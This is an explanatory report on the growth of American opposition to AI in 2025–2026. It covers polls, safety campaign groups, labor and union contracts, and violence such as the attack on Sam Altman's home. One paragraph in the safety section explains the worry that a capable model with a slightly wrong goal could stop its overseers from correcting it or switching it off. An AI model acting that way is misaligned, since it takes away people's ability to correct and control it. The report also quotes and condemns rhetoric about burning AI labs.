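# The strands of opposition to AI, and how violence affects AI safety advocates

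## What the AI backlash is and how its parts can be told apart

The AI backlash is the growth of opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) during 2025 and 2026, above all in the United States. Writers use the phrase loosely. Lim (2026), in *AI backlash*, applies it to people in Michigan who resist data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) uses it for a populist mood, which the technology journalist Jasmine Sun defines as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, groups together worries about jobs, the environment, AI in warfare, psychological harm to users, dependence on AI tools and human extinction. The phrase now also covers a few violent acts, including the April 2026 attack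 on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

So the word covers opinions that people give to pollsters, campaigns that people organise, and crimes. The opinions are the easiest to measure.

### General opinion in 2026

In an often-quoted poll, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3 to rate a list of names on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. For "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", 26% chose a positive answer, 46% a negative one and 27% neutral. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance of positive over negative answers, which led to the claim that AI is less popular than Donald Trump or the immigration agency ICE. The claim is true only of that balance. More voters were negative about Trump (53%) and ICE (56%) than about AI, and 47% were very negative about each of them, against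 22% for AI. AI's balance was worse because fewer voters rated it positively. In the same poll, The Washington Times (2026) reports, 57% of voters said that the costs of AI outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite.

Later polls mostly point the same way, though the numbers vary considerably with the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five surveys from 2026 that sampled people at random, excluding the many polls that use online panels anyone can join. More people were negative than positive in all five. They include the June survey behind Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and the October poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports nearly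 the same answer to a question asked in March and again in September. The exception among the later polls is Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which found an even split.

| Poll | When (2026) | What people had to choose between | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Feb 27–Mar 3 | Positive, neutral or negative feelings toward AI | 46% | 26% | 27% |
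| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited, or both equally | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | More harm than good in day-to-day life, or more good than harm | 53% | 34% | none |
| Navigator Research | Oct 1–5 | Unfavorable or favorable view of AI | 45% | 46% | none |
| ABC News | Oct 9–13 | AI is bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | none |

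When a poll offers a middle answer, most mild optimists choose it, which is why the positive share is 9% in one row and 42% in another. The same caution applies to a September poll by NBC News (2026), in which 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. The difference between that figure and the 46% in March doesn't measure a change in opinion, because the March poll asked a different question and surveyed registered voters rather than all adults. A month before the even split in early October, Navigator Research had found 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable. The shift may be a real recovery, though the ABC poll taken a week after the even split shows no sign of one.

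The Pew Research Center series is the best evidence of change over time, because Pew has asked almost the same question every year. The share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Most of the rise in general worry therefore came two years before the campaigns that people now call a backlash. More recently, the share among adults under 30, who used to be less worried than older adults, rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Worry has also turned into organised resistance. According to Nolan, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 proposed data center projects, worth $98 billion in total, between April and June 2025.

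People also worry about different things, some more than others. ABC News reports that in the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, 65% a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, 54% a high risk of more economic inequality and 33% a high risk of human extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, a much larger share, 73%, were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The two results are compatible, because people can be somewhat concerned about an event they think is unlikely, and the word "potentially" makes it easier to say yes.

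Most Americans favor restraining AI development but not abolishing it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% said American companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports as its headline finding that Americans want to slow development without stopping it, and AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% find the pace too fast.

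This doesn't mean that 57% of Americans actively oppose AI. In the same poll, half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally. Answering a poll takes little effort and doesn't require choosing a specific target. People who tell a pollster that AI is bad for society may never attend a meeting about it, and those who do have to choose which meeting to attend.

### Why one word misleads

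One group of neighbors might be fighting an electrical substation that would feed a new data center at the end of their road, while a group in another city wants governments to sign a treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both groups may oppose the same company. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in the Michigan project that Lim describes. It is also one of the developers of advanced AI whose work the organisation PauseAI wants suspended until safety measures catch up.

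The two groups share little beyond that, and either could get everything it asked for without helping the other. If the company moved its substation and servers to an empty desert, the neighbors would get what they wanted, but the treaty campaigners would gain nothing. If governments signed the treaty, the company might still run its present models in the same building, with the same noise and demand for power.

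Interests diverge even within what looks like a single camp. Construction workers build data centers for a living, so workers' fears for their jobs don't always make them allies of people who oppose data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides.

The breadth of the opposition hides these differences. Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, describe resistance that crosses party lines and ask how long that can last. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, cites the passage of a statewide moratorium (a temporary legal halt) in New York as a sign of how fast the movement is growing in both Democratic and Republican areas. This is good evidence of agreement about data centers but poor evidence of agreement about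 AI, since a conservative farmer and a progressive tenant can object to the same building for reasons unrelated to what its computers are used for.

Using the single word "backlash" leads to two bad inferences. The first is to count everyone who dislikes AI as a supporter of whichever campaign is under discussion, so that a majority against new data centers is taken as a majority for a treaty. The second is to blame one group for another's acts. In April 2026 someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Three days later someone attacked Altman's home, and the person accused of it had written about human extinction. The New Republic treats both incidents, together with polls on jobs and on young people's anger, as signs of one growing populist backlash. The two attacks may well share a climate of distrust,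 but they involved different complaints and different kinds of targets.

### Six questions for sorting the opposition

A strand, as the word is used from this point on, is a part of the opposition to AI that shares a main complaint, a target and a demand. Six questions help to tell one strand from another:

1. What is the complaint?
2. Who or what is the target?
3. What do the opponents demand?
4. Where do they pursue it: in a council, a court, a workplace, a legislature, the street or the pulpit?
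5. Who takes part?
6. Would the complaint vanish if AI were safe, clean, well sited or fairly shared?

The first three questions define a strand, and the next two mostly confirm which strand it is. People who want to stop a particular building go to the officials who can refuse a permit, and if those officials will not listen, they try to remove them. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) reports a wave of recall campaigns against local officials. People who want to stop a kind of technology have no such official to go to, so they need action from a national legislature or from several governments at once. In the meantime, they tend to march outside the offices of AI companies.

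The sixth question asks what would satisfy the opponents. It is the most useful question because people often voice several complaints, and only some of those explain their opposition. The answers separate five strands. Opponents who would be satisfied by proof that advanced AI is safe belong to the safety strand, and those who would be satisfied by a fair share of the money and secure work belong to the labor strand. Environmental opponents would accept a facility that used little water and clean power, whereas local land-use opponents want it somewhere else, however clean it is. Some religious opponents would object to a machine that takes over human judgment or human company even if it were safe, clean, far away and fairly owned.

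A protest in Michigan in July 2026 shows the use and limits of the test. A photograph printed with Lim's essay shows a demonstrator holding a sign that reads "Water is Life" in front of a planned data center. Taken alone, the sign is an environmental complaint, and a cooling system that needed hardly any water should resolve it. But The Fulcrum reports that opponents of such projects also complain about electricity bills and secret deals, which no cooling system would resolve. The test sorts complaints more reliably than it sorts people, because one person can hold all three complaints at once.

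The five strands also have no natural place for two of the worries on Nolan's list, warfare and psychological harm. A parent who sues a chatbot company after the death of a child opposes that company and might be satisfied by a safer product, but the danger has little to do with the catastrophes that the safety strand is about.

### Terms for the effects of radicals and violence

Safety advocates are people and groups who work lawfully to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Explaining how violence affects them requires a few terms from the study of social movements.

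A radical flank is a group within a movement whose tactics or aims are visibly more extreme than those of the rest. The less extreme groups are called the moderate faction. The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975 to describe the revolutionary women's groups of her day, which could make other feminist organisations appear respectable by comparison. A radical flank need not be violent, and most of Freeman's revolutionaries were not.

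A violent fringe consists of individuals or groups who attack or threaten people or property in the name of a cause, whether or not they belong to any organisation. The man who shot the abortion doctor George Tiller in a Kansas church in 2009 was part of the anti-abortion movement's violent fringe, although the large anti-abortion organisations condemned the killing. The distinction between a violent fringe and a radical flank matters because much of the research concerns radical flanks, while a lone attacker may not belong to any organisation.

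Legitimacy is acceptance by the public, the press and officials that a group is a proper participant in the debate. Policy influence is a change in laws, official decisions or company practice that would not have happened without the group. In a dispute over recycled paper, the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests, and Staples responded by turning for help to the milder Environmental Defense Fund. By treating the Fund as a proper partner, Staples gave it legitimacy. If Staples then sold more recycled paper than it otherwise would have, the difference was policy influence, though it is debatable which of the two groups deserves the credit. A group can have legitimacy without policy influence if officials invite it to every hearing but follow none of its advice.

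Scholars disagree about how radicals affect support for moderates in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two rival predictions. The contrast prediction is that moderates gain support because they look more reasonable next to radicals. The assimilation prediction is that moderates lose support because people judge them as if they were like the radicals.

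Within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home, opposing predictions appeared about how it would affect the movement. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* quotes the Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam, who said that radical outbursts can give a movement's moderate wings more credibility, and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who feared that such attacks would discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. McAdam was drawing on the history of other movements and Fournes was speaking from inside this one, but neither had data on AI yet. Both also assumed that the public would see the attacker and the advocates as parts of one movement. The public probably would if the attacker wrote about extinction, but if the attacker left a note about data centers, it would depend on whether people distinguish between the strands of opposition to AI.

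## Opposition based on the danger of advanced AI

People in the safety strand oppose AI because they think future systems could kill everyone or take control of the world from humanity. They focus on the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They want governments to halt or tightly limit that work, and they make this demand to legislatures, at international summits and outside the companies' offices.

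For years most of these opponents were researchers and policy specialists. Many came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Plenty of them like technology. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared in November 2025, a commenter from PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI", saying that most people in the group call themselves techno-optimists. They can say so because PauseAI's opposition would end if developers could prove that advanced systems are safe (the sixth sorting question, about what would make the complaint vanish), and because members don't have to object to simpler AI such as spam filters in the meantime.

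### The argument for a halt

The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that are more capable than people.
2. Nobody has a reliable method for controlling such systems.
3. Competition stops any single company or country from holding back.
4. So governments must set limits, and they must do it together.

The companies developing advanced AI say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, defines AGI as AI that is more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. Such a system would also be good at AI research, so it could help design its successor, and a few rounds of this could lead to superintelligence.

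The worry about control comes from how engineers make these systems. They train a model on examples and rewards instead of programming its goals directly, and then look at how it behaves. A model that does well in every test may still have learned a slightly wrong goal, and the error may show only in a situation the tests didn't cover. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a model more capable than its overseers could keep them from correcting it. It would have a reason to do so even without malice, because it can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, if people switch it off. Stop AI compares the danger to the way humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction.

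Advocates differ on how certain the catastrophe is. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, including Sam Altman and the three most-cited AI researchers in the world, according to ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*. The organisers of a march in Washington go much further in *March to Stop Superintelligence*. They believe that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, and they add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Stop AI holds that no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one.

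Stop AI's demand for proof that AI will stay safe forever is hard to defend on its own, because no experiment can show that about any machine. The group can answer that other machines don't endanger the whole human species, but its case then depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, which a demand for proof doesn't settle. Humans in Control, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has a less strict standard and would allow superintelligence given "strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled".

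Most of the disagreement with outsiders is about control. Altman signed the 2023 statement and OpenAI kept building AI, so a person can evidently accept that extinction is a serious risk without supporting a halt. Some developers expect to solve the problem of control as they build. Others think that if careful companies stop, careless ones will build advanced AI first.

Competition is also a problem for the advocates, because if it is strong enough to keep every company in the race, it will tempt governments to cheat on a treaty. Humans in Control therefore asks for an agreement that countries can verify. Stop AI has a less developed plan. It hopes to win in the United States first and then, if the governments of China and Russia won't listen, to help their citizens resist peacefully.

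### The groups and their demands

The groups' demands and tactics vary independently, so the groups can't be ranked on a single scale from mild to extreme. ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the startup Conjecture, briefs lawmakers and holds no demonstrations. More than 100 UK lawmakers now support its campaign. Yet it wants to prohibit superintelligence outright, which is as drastic as anything protesters demand.

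The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, works largely through open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. In October 2025 it asked for a ban on superintelligence, and PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reports that this statement had 100,000 signatures by the following month. The institute has also promoted a Pro-Human AI Declaration with 33 principles, including criminal liability for executives over some egregious harms and labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot. A person could agree with both measures without fearing extinction, so support for the declaration is weak evidence of support for a ban.

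Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold to do it, and the group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on animal welfare.

| Group | Demand | Usual tactics | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
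| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, advertising | Over 300 lawmakers briefed in four countries |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Open letters, grants | 100,000 signatures in 2025 |
| PauseAI | Pause the most capable AI until developers can prove it is safe | Protests, volunteer lobbying | About 15 national chapters |
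| PauseAI US | Pause by international treaty | Local groups, meetings with lawmakers, protests | Over 50 local groups in 25 states; 194 meetings |
| Humans in Control | Verifiable agreement not to build AI that people can't control | Volunteer teams, pressure on candidates in the 2028 election | First teams; presentations in several states |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI | Blockades, protests | Five co-leaders |

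PauseAI's protests have grown but are still small. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that a year before it was written, the UK chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The chapter has since helped to organise the largest AI protest in the world, a march of about 300 people through London in February 2026. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the group holds small protests because they bring in recruits and because the subject is new enough that even small protests get good press coverage.

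The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter inspired the name of the protest group PauseAI, is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

Stop AI grew out of a quarrel inside PauseAI, which forbids breaking the law in protest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to do so, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". They started Stop AI in 2024. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser announced a sit-in at the company's gate that October and described a small blockade as a feasible way to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side". In February 2025 police arrested three members, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors. The pending case drew more attention when someone from the San Francisco public defender's office walked onto a stage where Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena.

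Stop AI's demands are also the most sweeping. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. Its proposal would first limit training to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per model, about what GPT-4 took, and later to 10¹². A laptop can do 10¹² operations in seconds, so the lower limit, taken literally, would outlaw nearly every neural network in use. The lower figure may be a mistake, since the proposal compares it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, which is measured in operations per second, not total operations. The proposal would also let members of a profession vote to ban AI tools from their work and would outlaw AI-generated images and text. These last two demands belong more to the labor strand, and a proof of safety wouldn't satisfy them.

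To achieve these goals, Stop AI hopes to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. It takes this threshold from political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments.

All of these groups that have published a position on violence reject it. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes Stop AI's website as saying that "Non-violent resistance is the only answer," and the group's proposal promises to condemn anyone who turns violent. However, Kirchner reportedly renounced nonviolence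 shortly before OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

### Working inside institutions or building a movement

Until a few years ago, nearly all safety advocacy took place in private. Advocates took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, an approach that activists call the inside game. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

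Those reversals are the best argument for a mass movement. A lawmaker who is convinced by a briefing still has little reason to act if no voters are asking for action. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and then asked for more public support. On the industry's side, investors and AI executives launched a network of political funds in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor AI development.

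Organisers also distrust the position of safety advocates who work inside AI companies. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative, whereas some safety advocates still think of certain AI companies as the good guys. An advocate employed by an AI company may improve its safety work, but may also help it look responsible while it builds more powerful models.

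People who prefer to influence policy from the inside fear losing control of the message. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would end up with crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and would tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that in an alliance with the wider opposition to AI, passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm the experts, and gives the quarrel over data centres' water use as an example. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* adds that climate protesters had a scientific consensus behind them and AI protesters do not, and compares a blockade over AGI to a climate protest in the middle of the 19th century.

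Both camps worry about polarisation. If one party adopts the cause, the other may reject it for that reason alone. De Simone said that this had happened to climate policy in the United States and that his movement must avoid it "at all costs".

The record so far doesn't settle which approach works better. Insiders won policies, though a new president undid one of the largest. Movement builders have gained recruits and meetings but hardly any laws. PauseAI US says its supporters made 500 calls as part of the successful effort to stop Congress from overriding state AI rules, but many larger groups also fought that proposal, and nobody can say how much the calls helped.

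The two camps also use each other's methods. PauseAI UK took an insider approach in getting 63 politicians to sign an open letter, and ControlAI partly credits thousands of messages from the public for its support in the UK Parliament. Still, choosing between the camps has led to personal losses. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore, an effective altruism organiser for a decade, writes that PauseAI forced her to quit her job and eventually to give up "a community I loved".

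### Who counts as moderate

PauseAI is more radical than a think tank because its members picket offices and demand a halt that many policy specialists consider unrealistic. It is more moderate than Stop AI because it obeys the law, and Stop AI is more moderate than someone who throws a firebomb.

In claims about how radicals affect moderates, PauseAI can play either role. It benefits as the moderate faction if Stop AI's blockades make it look reasonable, but it is the radical flank if its own protests do the same for a think tank. PauseAI US openly seeks to be the radical flank. It expects most of its good effect to come from "making more moderate AI Safety measures more possible", even if the world never signs the treaty it wants.

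Groups that share a demand and a rule against lawbreaking can still split over tone. By early September 2026 PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders, arguing that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one critic described Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees as an indirect call for state violence. Another participant replied that civilised societies hold trials instead of using violence. Some of Elmore's defenders thought her harshness made it easier for others to voice milder criticism, which is what the contrast prediction would imply for tone.

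Most of the public will probably never hear of these distinctions. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, Goldman's article in *Fortune* described PauseAI and Stop AI as two "anti-AI groups with similar names".

### The charge that the argument leads to violence

Critics link the safety strand to violence mainly because of what its members believe. Its advocates say that everyone who loses the fight over superintelligence may die, whereas a neighbor who loses a fight over a substation has to put up with noise and perhaps a higher electricity bill. Counting incidents would not single out the safety strand, since the gunman who shot at the Indianapolis councilman's home left a note about data centers.

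Some safety advocates believe that a small number of identifiable people are about to cause billions of deaths, perhaps within a few years, and admit that lawful protest may fail. Critics ask why these advocates stop at petitions, since most people think it permissible to use force against someone who is about to commit murder if nothing milder will stop him. *You can't trust violence*, a post by an advocate who rejects this reasoning, records the usual taunt: "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies".

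Some people who press this point mean that the advocates are insincere, since they don't act as people in mortal danger would. Others mean that the advocates' rhetoric can lead to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" without any explicit call for violence. Her claim requires only that a few frightened people find the inference convincing, even if it is invalid, so an advocate could refute the inference without addressing her worry.

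Critics can also quote particular statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to use force to uphold limits on AI. He was writing about governments, but the philosopher Émile Torres, then a prominent supporter of Stop AI, warned in 2025 that members of the safety community might start to talk of "targeted killings", and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman that year and quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

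Stop AI's proposal shows how high stakes can lead people to accept what they would otherwise reject. The group writes that criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead", and it defends a rapid phase-out of most neural networks by saying that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". The proposal also rules out violence, but its longest argument against violence is that it doesn't work. A reader who doubted that argument but accepted the rest would find little else in the proposal to deter them from violence.

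Advocates who soften their language to avoid Weiss-Blatt's charge risk seeming insincere. A participant in the discussion of PauseAI US argued that people who felt their lives were in danger would at least protest, and might go to any length. Listeners will therefore conclude that an advocate who proposes only debate and persuasion doesn't believe in the danger.

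## Opposition over jobs, pay and creative work

People in the labor strand object to what AI does to their working lives, and would object even if nobody thought AI could become dangerous. They mainly blame employers who bring AI into the workplace, though writers and artists also blame the companies that trained models on their work. They demand job guarantees, payment and a say in how employers use the technology, and they pursue these demands through contract negotiations, picketing, lawsuits and state legislation. They include screen actors, nurses and young people who haven't found a first job.

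The sixth sorting question, what would make the complaint vanish, is harder to answer here because the strand contains four different complaints, and a remedy for one may leave the others unresolved. Secure work and a fair share of the money would still satisfy most people in this strand.

### Four complaints that people often merge

Job losses get the most attention. *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* (Shapero) describes a press conference where the heads of the auto workers' union, two teachers' unions and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, joined Senator Bernie Sanders to warn about them. Unions respond with contract clauses against layoffs. A toolkit for local unions from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT (2026)) quotes one from Eastern Illinois University, which promises that no union position will disappear through layoffs "as a direct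 result" of generative AI. Under this wording, the university could still leave posts empty when people retire, or cut them for budget reasons once AI had made the cuts manageable. *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (Labor Heritage Foundation) describes a broader promise to seven booksellers in Washington, D.C., that AI may enhance their work but not replace or displace human labor.

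Workers can also lose bargaining power without losing their jobs, and a ban on layoffs wouldn't prevent that. If a studio can credibly threaten to generate a character by computer, a human actor may accept a lower fee even if the studio never carries out the threat.

Workers who still have jobs complain about surveillance. An employer can use AI to track staff, score them and decide whom to discipline, all without replacing anyone. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports a poll in which 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, and 72% of voters wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce AI. Both statements are easy to agree with, so the figures are weak evidence of support for any particular law.

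The last complaint is that creative work is used without consent or payment. In *AI, meet CBA*, Phillips relays the story of a Tacoma News Tribune reporter who found a new version of a colleague's feature about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar. The paper's owner, McClatchy, had put the article through an AI tool that rewrites and repackages stories, and the new version appeared without the colleague's name. American employers normally own the copyright in what their staff write, so the colleague probably had no claim. Instead, the reporters' union, the NewsGuild, made AI policy a centerpiece of its contract campaign.

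### Contracts, strikes, lawsuits and bills

Collective bargaining is this strand's most distinctive tool. American law requires an employer with a recognised union to bargain in good faith about pay, hours and working conditions, though not to agree to anything. If talks fail, the union can strike. Once they sign a contract, the union can usually take violations to a neutral arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Safety advocates have no comparable tool, since an AI company can ignore a protest outside its office without breaking any agreement.

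Unions have won more in bargaining than job guarantees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* lists limits on surveillance among their gains, and MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes an agreement that brings health workers into decisions about AI. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and employers can refuse union demands. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign of employer resistance.

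Freelance writers and artists usually have no employer to bargain with, so they sue. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books but not build a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for the piracy. Under the judge's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book before training on it might owe the authors nothing more, so the settlement only partly resolves their complaint.

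State legislation can cover workers who have neither a union nor a copyright. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His more recent executive order on AI didn't satisfy the unions. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) quotes Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, calling it "just more research, and what we need is action".

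### The screen actors' contract of 2026

SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios and streaming companies. An impasse over AI helped cause the 2023 actors' strike. By the time the two sides met again in 2026, the London studio Particle6 had created Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress".

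The contract has different rules for digital replicas and "Synthetics". A digital replica copies an identifiable actor, who has rights to consent and payment. A Synthetic is a figure that generative AI produces for a role in which no human has been cast. It looks like a real person but isn't recognisable as any particular one, and no human voices it. Producers can use a Synthetic without getting anyone's consent or paying anyone a fee.

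According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, observers expected the union to demand what the industry called a "Tilly Tax". A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a union member's wages for the role into a compensation fund, so producers would have saved nothing on wages by replacing an actor. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical.

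The union won a test and a procedure instead. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Producers state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.
- They must show that value in comparison with a digital replica as well as with a live actor.
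- They must notify the union and bargain with it on a strict schedule.
- If they break these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

The comparison with a replica is probably the strongest part. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a human must explain why a replica of a paid, consenting actor wouldn't work. The weakest part is the phrase "significant additional value", which the contract doesn't define. "Do not intend" is also weaker than a promise not to.

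So the union traded a known price for an uncertain one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a costly delay for a production with a shooting schedule. He argues that the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". That seems plausible while studios are unsure how arbitrators will rule, but a few rulings in the studios' favor would remove much of the risk.

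The same contract has much weaker rules on AI training. A studio that sells an outside company the right to train a public AI product on its films must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license, including any payment. Actors get no veto and no guaranteed share. The rule doesn't mention studios that train their own models.

Members approved the contract in June 2026. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (Fuster, 2026) reports 91.42% in favor on a turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of those eligible voted yes. Few members voted against the contract, but the low turnout doesn't show much enthusiasm for it either. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says that the employers proposed the fourth year. Actors will therefore have to work with the undefined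 phrase for a year longer than under a normal contract, while the technology keeps improving.

In July, Pierrepont (2026) reported in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* that Norwood would star in a feature film, *Misaligned*, as an AI being with no body and no childhood. The union warned producers who had signed its contract that they must give notice and bargain if they use a synthetic performer. Producers who haven't signed have no such duties, and even a signatory could argue that an AI character isn't a human role. Crabtree-Ireland himself had given a synthetic character as one reason producers might offer.

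No arbitration under the clause has become public since. The clause may be deterring studios, or they may never have much wanted to use Synthetics, as their own negotiating position suggests. The union has kept bargaining in the same way. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) describes a television animation deal as expanding AI protections. The deal went to members in October, and they had approved it by the end of the month, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

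### Anger among the young and the evidence on jobs

Most young people have no such contract. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 and compared their answers with those from a year earlier.

| Response | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes me excited | 36% | 22% |
| AI makes me hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| AI makes me angry | 22% | 31% |
| Risks of AI in the workforce outweigh benefits (employed respondents) | 37% | 48% |
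| Benefits outweigh risks (employed respondents) | 20% | 15% |

Fear about work may explain the anger. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski says that dimmer prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the change. The growing pessimism of young people with jobs fits his explanation.

Fear about work explains other results in the survey less well. Anxiety about AI held steady at about 42%, although growing fear for jobs should have raised it. Eight in ten respondents also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools would make learning harder in the future. Anger was far more common among those who never use AI (59%) than among daily users (18%), perhaps because angry people avoid it. Gallup says only that skepticism "may be related" to concerns about work and learning, so the survey supports fear about work as one cause of the hostility but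 doesn't show that it is the main one.

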